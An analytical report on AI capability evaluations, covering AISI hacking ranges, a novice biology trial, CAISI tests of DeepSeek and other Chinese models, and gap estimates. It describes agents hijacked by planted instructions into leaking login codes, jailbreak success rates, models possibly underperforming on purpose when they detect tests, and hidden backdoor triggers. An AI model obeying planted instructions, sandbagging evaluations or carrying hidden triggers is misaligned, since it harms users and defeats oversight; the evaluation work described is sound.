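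Two rounds of work at the research organization RAND suggest that recent models already help novices a lot with hacking. In the first round, RAND gave participants chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to solve a set of hacking challenges. The chatbots did not improve participants' results by a statistically significant amount, and even those with some technical background almost never solved the harder challenges. In the second round, described in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own commands. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

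The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what those participants could not. This is plausible, although the researchers ran the agent themselves in the second round. They used simple prompts that required no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process hung. The result is less informative about a state hacking unit, because professional hackers could presumably have solved these challenges without help.

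Spies also care more than most criminals about staying hidden. A gang that attacks thousands of companies can succeed even if most of them notice, but an intelligence service may want to read a ministry's email for years. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial testing firm Irregular, compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% for evasion. An overall hacking score could therefore exaggerate how much the newer model would help a spy agency.

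### UK AISI's hacking results

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the result doesn't show that it is bad at attacking such equipment.

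A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos was twice as good as the older one. If the older version's true success rate were only 7%, it would still succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. If its true rate were 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely. The 95% interval for the older version's 3 successes in 10 therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. The interval for the newer version's 6 in 10 runs from about 26% to 88%, so the two overlap from about 26% to 65%.

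Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, so it helps to compare the results directly. If the two versions' nine successes in 20 attempts were divided at random between two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

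| Model | Range | Completed attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
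| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The Last Ones range has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. A confidence interval can't correct for these omissions. In a real company, a security team could disconnect a machine, reset passwords or quietly watch the intruder. A model that makes fifty noisy attempts before one works can do well on the range, but a bank's security staff might stop it within an hour. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI attackers against some defenses and found that the attackers left warning signals and that their results varied a lot from run to run. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

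The last two rows of the table come from a harder range, Zero Energy, which AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. Automated software protects the individual machines, and AISI did not plant a weakness for the model to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers gave the models no guidance beyond the goal of obtaining an encoded administrator password from the research network.

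UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The difference is too large to be chance, even if Sol had only a few attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra worked equally well on real networks, an attacker could try a hundred of them for about $17,000, which would be very useful to a state short of experts.

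The result comes close to meeting OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level, which is carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal. But the network was less hardened than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no login credentials, but AISI accepts that they began from "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows little about whether they could have got in from outside. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so the mistake doesn't make the simulated network unrealistic.

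AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, real users or old equipment and, most importantly, nobody to respond to an attack. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

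Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened". The router mistake and the amount of time each tester allowed may also explain part of the difference. Anyone setting a threshold based on that term would need to describe the target in much more detail.

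AISI ran both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results show what the models can do without those safeguards. To get the same results, a customer would need a jailbreak that kept working through many hours of attack, during which the developer could notice and close the account.

The difference between what a model can do and how people use it may also answer skeptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Their doubts led Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to examine the public evidence. The skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. AISI's result of 3 in 10 for both models supports the comparison. The lack of a catastrophe suggests that a high test score does not lead directly to disaster, but it is weak evidence about ability, since safeguards,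 slow-moving criminals and competent defenders could all have contributed to it.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

Most public studies of whether models help people with dangerous biology have involved only planning an experiment or finding information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. This was not a government test, and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The funders had input into the design but no authority over it.

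Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked through harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They had no instructor or written protocol. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

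On the main measure, a participant succeeded only by completing all three of those core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models either cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

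The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial makes a very large effect on novices less likely, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

People with the models did slightly better on the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with the models also got further into almost every task, even when they didn't finish.

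The models were least helpful in the DNA assembly task, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The main reason not to apply these figures to late 2026 is that the models are old. Most of the work used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the work ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. A newer model might not make the same mistakes with DNA sequences. RAND's two studies show how quickly a finding of no uplift can become outdated, since less than a year separated the chatbots that barely helped from the agent that solved everything. Findings about biology may change more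 slowly, because a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, while a hacking agent can carry out its own commands.

The trial also provides little evidence about a state weapons program, which would employ trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more from a model than novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. If so, a model that doesn't help novices could still save experts weeks of work. Testing this would require a second trial that recruits experienced scientists and mainly measures how much time they save. Neither trial would cover everything a weapons program needs. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

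A trial like this would be even harder to run publicly for nuclear and chemical weapons. Secrecy around the Energy Department's tests also prevents outsiders from checking its methods. An official who reads only that a model "passed" should at least ask what kind of attacker the testers assumed and what they compared the model with.

### How a test can mislead

The usual sign of weak elicitation is a score that keeps rising as testers add tokens, better tools or more attempts. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI capped a separate set of shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under that cap, but solved it every time when the cap was removed.

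The right test budget depends on the attacker. A limit of a few hundred dollars may be realistic for a teenager, but a state could spend thousands of times as much on an important target and have experts guide the model. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, although a state unit would probably use them that way. Its results are a lower bound on what these models can do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

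Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. If a model's training data included the test or its solution, the model can score well by remembering. Testers can suspect this when a model does much better on published tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty, or when it produces the answer without the work that should lead to it. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which stops a model from looking up a solution but can't remove one it learned in training. Zero Energy also had no planted route, which helps more because there was no official solution to leak. Contamination is a greater risk for The Last Ones now that AISI has published a detailed description of it, although this doesn't mean any model has cheated.

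A model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. Pistillo and Stix warn that a model could underperform on purpose and so hide a dangerous ability, and they expect future models to become better at noticing evaluations. In a test of safeguards, a model might refuse a request that it would answer for a real customer. Signs of this behavior include written reasoning that mentions a test, failures on easy tasks by a model that solves harder ones, and results that change when testers make the setting more realistic. None of these is conclusive, since a model can fail an easy task by accident or notice a test without acting on it.

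Saturation is easier to spot, because scores bunch up near 100%. It has become a serious problem for AISI's estimates of how fast hacking ability is growing. AISI measures that ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the trend predicted, but AISI couldn't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

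Harder tests may not last long either. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. AISI plans a new version with stronger barriers inside the network and separate starting points inside and outside it. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with live defenders, which would fill the largest gap in the current ranges. But these tests cost much more to build and run, and a model's score would depend partly on the defenders' skill, so testers would have to use equally skilled defenders each time to compare models. With the easier ranges, testers can't tell whether one model is far ahead if both score 100%, which is a particular problem when comparing an American model with a Chinese one.

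## Testing a Chinese model

CAISI's American partners can give it a model before release, often with reduced safeguards, and their engineers can help if it doesn't run properly. CAISI has no such arrangement with Chinese developers, so it can start testing a new Chinese model only once the public, including criminals, can use it. But the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so CAISI can run these on machines it controls and test them for as long as it likes.

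### The downloaded model and the app

A downloaded model is in some ways easier to test than one behind a company's online service. It stays the same from one test to the next, whereas a company can change its service without telling anyone. The developer can't see the test questions or give the testers' account special treatment. Testers can also weaken the model's safeguards themselves by retraining it, so they don't have to ask the developer for a special version. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in November 2026 that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing would strip the safeguards from one recent Chinese model.

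Getting the model to perform at its best is harder without the developer's help, and the wrong settings would lower its score. CAISI can check its setup by repeating a test whose score the developer has published, as it did for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. That check used science questions, so it would expose a badly configured model but not a poor set of hacking tools.

Many people use DeepSeek's app or website rather than downloading a model, which sends whatever they type to the company. In 2025, the House Select Committee on China called the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop. The committee cited DeepSeek's ties to China's security and surveillance infrastructure and the amount of data it collects. Benchmarks cannot confirm or refute this claim; an investigator would have to trace where the app sends its data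 and find out who can demand it there. On who can demand the data, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) cites a 2017 Chinese law that compels all organizations and citizens to assist national intelligence work.

An American company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers doesn't send its data to DeepSeek, but it takes on a different risk, according to the security firm HiddenLayer, which examined DeepSeek's R1 model. Running R1 locally can involve switching on a setting that lets code supplied with a model run on the user's computer. That code could do anything other software can, including steal files. A programmer can read the code before running it, though, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers that make up the model.

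### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST published CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It was the first comprehensive US government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI tested R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, as well as an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance, and the others presumably covered security and political slant.

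TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service. CAISI's results therefore don't show what DeepSeek's app does with users' data or whether the app has extra filters.

In a hijacking test, testers give the agent an ordinary job, such as going through a user's email, and check whether it follows instructions they have planted there. For earlier tests on an Anthropic model, CAISI used AgentDojo, a free testing kit from researchers at ETH Zurich. According to NIST, the kit simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, along with tools for the agent to use in each.

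Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on American frontier models. TechRepublic reports that the original R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

An attacker can usually try more than once, so a 4% success rate is not very reassuring either. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts against R1 would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Against an American model, the attacker would need about 100 attempts to reach 98%. Needing more attempts would slow an attacker down and give the company more chances to notice, but a bank would still need other protections around the agent.

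CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, and the American models answered 8%. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, one DeepSeek model complied with every request in another set, which asked for help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams or running romance frauds. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

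For the censorship test, CAISI asked 190 questions on Chinese history and politics in both English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. CAISI checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's position. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models. The rates that TechRepublic gives are fairly low: 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2–3% for the American models.

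CAISI found that GPT-5 mini was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 at a similar level of performance. DeepSeek is known for low prices, but developers charge by the token, so a model with a low price per token can still cost more overall if it uses many more tokens on a task.

NIST has since published CAISI's evaluations of several other Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and GLM-5.2, by Zhipu (also called Z.ai), in July 2026. CNAS counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models by mid-August.

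### Was the comparison fair?

Critics can object to the DeepSeek evaluation's choice of American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the earlier models' scores on eight benchmarks, which show how much this choice matters.

| Benchmark (% of tasks solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
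| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could not have chosen GPT-5 or Opus 4, so for that company DeepSeek was often the stronger option. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" is much easier to defend if GPT-5 is included.

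V3.1 came last on both hacking benchmarks, though, so the choice of American models doesn't explain that result. Of the subjects tested, hacking bears most directly on national security.

The cost finding was weaker. An article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC objected that people can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines without paying DeepSeek. It added that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newer versions, which the company had just released at less than half the price. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI acknowledged limits to its cost comparison. The 35% figure also predates CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

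Another objection is that weak safeguards are common and not particular to Chinese models. In early 2025, the network equipment company Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on several leading models, using 50 requests from a public list of 400 harmful behaviors. It succeeded every time against R1 and 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1, according to SecurityWeek. The rates for the other models ranged from 36% to 96%, so the program succeeded on only two more requests against R1 than against the next weakest model.

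This is a good argument against treating R1's jailbreak score as evidence of Chinese intentions. The weakness can still cause harm, though, and Chinese open-weight models don't all have to be as weak as R1. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But NIST (2026) pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are.

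The political presentation of the DeepSeek report gave critics more to complain about. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI". The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill Congress advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. An office that tests Chinese models will have trouble looking neutral when its own government is promoting American competitors.

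CAISI's best defense is that it has also published results that don't fit this message, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's better security. Outsiders can check much of its work. Anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. They can't do the same for CAISI's tests of unreleased American models. So far, the criticisms weaken Lutnick's conclusions more than they weaken CAISI's measurements.

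### From a test score to a national-security risk

NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results says that security shortcomings and censorship may pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security. Weak safeguards, political slant, hidden behavior and data access could each put different people at risk, and each requires its own evidence.

R1's jailbreak results matter most for casual misuse. A teenager who wants help with a scam may give up if the model refuses, but a foreign intelligence service could retrain the model or use a different one. The risk from serious attackers depends on how well the model can hack once its safeguards are removed, and in 2025 DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking than the American models in the comparison.

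By the autumn of 2026, Chinese models were better at cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committee also cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These break-ins are better evidence of danger than a refusal rate, although they don't show how much the model contributed or whether another model would have worked as well.

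Hijacking mainly threatens the people who use the model. A hijacked agent that can move money or change passwords could do far more damage than one that only drafts restaurant descriptions. Chinese spies could exploit this weakness in a model used by an American power company, but so could any criminal. To call hijacking a national-security risk, an evaluator would need to know where companies use the model and what they let it control. CAISI measured how widely people download DeepSeek's models, but downloads don't provide that information.

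The evidence that political slant threatens Americans is weaker. In English, the difference between DeepSeek and the American models was only two or three percentage points, and CAISI measured what the models wrote, not whether readers believed it. The slant may matter more to people who read Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its list of questions before that test, so these figures aren't comparable with those for DeepSeek in 2025. A Chinese model's slant on Taiwan hardly matters to a company that uses the model to write software, unless the slant also affects the software.

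In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike published a study suggesting that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when the request mentioned topics Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, treats this as a possible sign of intent. It could also be an accident, because training a model to avoid a subject may make it worse at any task that mentions it. Flaws that only one particular attacker could use would be much stronger evidence of sabotage.

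Whatever the cause, an ordinary coding test would probably miss this, because its tasks don't mention Tibetans or Uyghurs. A deliberate backdoor would be even harder to find. Suppose a model wrote unsafe code only after seeing a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Testers trying a million sequences every second would need about four years to get through all 125 trillion possibilities. Testers who download the weights can also look inside the model, but no known method can reliably rule out a hidden trigger.

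NIST's key findings on DeepSeek include nothing about backdoors, although Lutnick had told CAISI to look for them. The models could still have backdoors, but a claim that they do needs evidence from outside the published findings.

CAISI's tests of the downloaded models provide no evidence for or against the concern about data access. That concern is well founded for the app, because of Chinese law and the company's data collection, but it doesn't apply to an American company that runs the weights on its own servers and controls their internet connection.

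### The House report of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The seven-month investigation looked at where the models come from, how their developers trained them, and whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

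The committees had good reason to think such models are common. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), originally published by Lawfare, reports that in August open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models. It adds that OpenRouter's records don't include companies that run the models on their own machines. Of the three companies the committees studied in detail, Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

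The committees concluded that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" on what these risks are. He points out that an AI system from any country may have security problems that are hard to detect. He is right that the warning alone gives no reason to prefer an American model. The committees would need to show that hidden problems are more likely in a Chinese model, for example because the Chinese government can pressure its developer.

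The committees have a stronger case about Chinese models that other companies adapt. A company can download a Chinese model, retrain it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. CAISI's evaluation of the original may not apply to the retrained version, and customers who don't know the origin can't look up the evaluation. Two of the committees' 12 recommendations address this: a standard for identifying where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and components in a system.

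The committees would also ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Federal cybersecurity grants could not pay for them, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and support an American open-weight alternative, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

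The report did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information because of a Chinese model. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the model's output as untrusted, checks the model files for tampering, accepts only safe file formats and uses several layers of protection. These precautions would also limit the damage from a hijacked agent.

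The committees cite the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE to justify acting before any harm appears. In 2012, a House committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping records of where companies use Chinese models, which costs little and would make a later ban easier to carry out. It is a weaker argument for banning all Chinese models now, because their weaknesses vary, as do the ways companies use them.

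A ban would also not prevent some of the most alarming cases in the report. Removing DeepSeek's models from federal offices would not have protected the South Korean banks, because it was the attacker who used the model. Nor would a ban stop a criminal from downloading Zhipu's model and using it against an American hospital. For these threats, the government's best use of a test is to warn defenders quickly about what a new model can do.

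### An assessment within 72 hours

Daniel Remler of CNAS proposed such a warning in June 2026. In *Red Lines*, he recommended that the Commerce Department publish a national-security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. The department had published only three assessments by then. Remler complained that they came out weeks or months after the models were released, and after the technical work was complete.

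The published dates support him. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and NIST published its evaluation 36 days later. According to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu released that model on June 16, 2026. The assessment is dated July 8, but NIST didn't publish it until July 17. Even if CAISI's testers had finished within 72 hours, a nine-day wait for publication would have put the results past Remler's deadline.

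Testers need to work quickly because nobody can recall a model's weights after release. A software company may choose a model in its first week and build a product on it. If testers publish an evaluation a month later, they have to persuade the company to start again. Attackers can also start using the model on the first day. If testers find that it can exploit a common type of flaw, a hospital would benefit from knowing before attackers have had a month to practice.

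Three days is long enough for hijacking, jailbreak and censorship tests, because testers can automate them and run many copies at once. A long hacking exercise is harder to fit in. GPT-6 Astra typically took nearly two days to complete an attack on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, so testers would have time for only one round of attempts and little time to fix mistakes. A trial of whether novices do better at biology with the model would take weeks, and a search for backdoors could continue indefinitely.

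Under this deadline, testers could show that a model is dangerous but could not reliably show that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-defended network within 72 hours clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have used poor settings or stopped too early, especially without the developer's help. The Commerce Department could therefore publish a short first notice and update it as longer tests finish. Remler also wants the Energy Department to set up a classified testing program for Chinese systems, which would suit the longer tests better.

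He argues that these assessments should focus on what Chinese models can do rather than how far they trail American ones. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat, he writes, even if an American system is better. He thinks relative rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. This approach is sensible for warning defenders, but testers still need a comparison to know whether a new model makes the threat worse. The right comparison is with the best model attackers could already get, which may be a Chinese model released a month earlier.

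The proposal depends on the government's willingness to publish and Chinese developers' willingness to keep releasing their weights, neither of which the testers control. CAISI's public reports have since stopped. In July 2026, CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. If that happened, American companies would be less likely to depend on the best Chinese models, and criminals would find them harder to get. But CAISI would either have to test them through an online service, where the developer could see every question, or have no access at all.

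## Estimating how far Chinese models are behind

Evaluators estimate the capability gap between American and Chinese models by placing them on a common scale, finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level, and counting the months between the two releases. Estimates made in 2026 range from about three months to about eight, even though most concern the same few Chinese models.

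### How scores become months

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the simplest formula, gap = D − T. D is the day the trailing model came out, and T is the first day any leading model had an equal or higher score. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the gap was 3.4 months. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood at 60. The formula only looks backwards, so it can't predict how long Zhipu will need to get from 51 to 60.

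Two models seldom have the same score, so anyone estimating the gap has to choose how to match them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 describes three options. Matching the trailing model to the leading model with the next-higher score makes the gap look too short, while using the one with the next-lower score makes it look too long. The third option is to fit smooth lines through both groups of models and measure the distance between the lines.

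The estimated gap depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 153.5. K2.6 is five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release and more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5's. A straight line between the two American models crosses 151.6 in late September, which gives a gap of just under seven months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which have the advantage of not depending on any one release date.

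### CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's best-known estimate is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a common scale, CAISI borrowed item response theory from human exams. Examiners use it to estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time, so they can compare students who sat different exams, as long as the exams overlap. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

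$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI took the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found the values of θ and δ that fit them best.

NIST reports ability in points, like a chess rating, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Lines fitted through each country's best models also showed a lag of roughly eight months.

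| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
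| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Ability in points | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's ability has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress. The margin doesn't account for the choice of tasks, which probably matters far more. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but lost badly on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. CAISI gives the five subjects equal weight, so a suite with more mathematics would have made DeepSeek look closer. But CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it couldn't pick the tests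 on which DeepSeek did worst.

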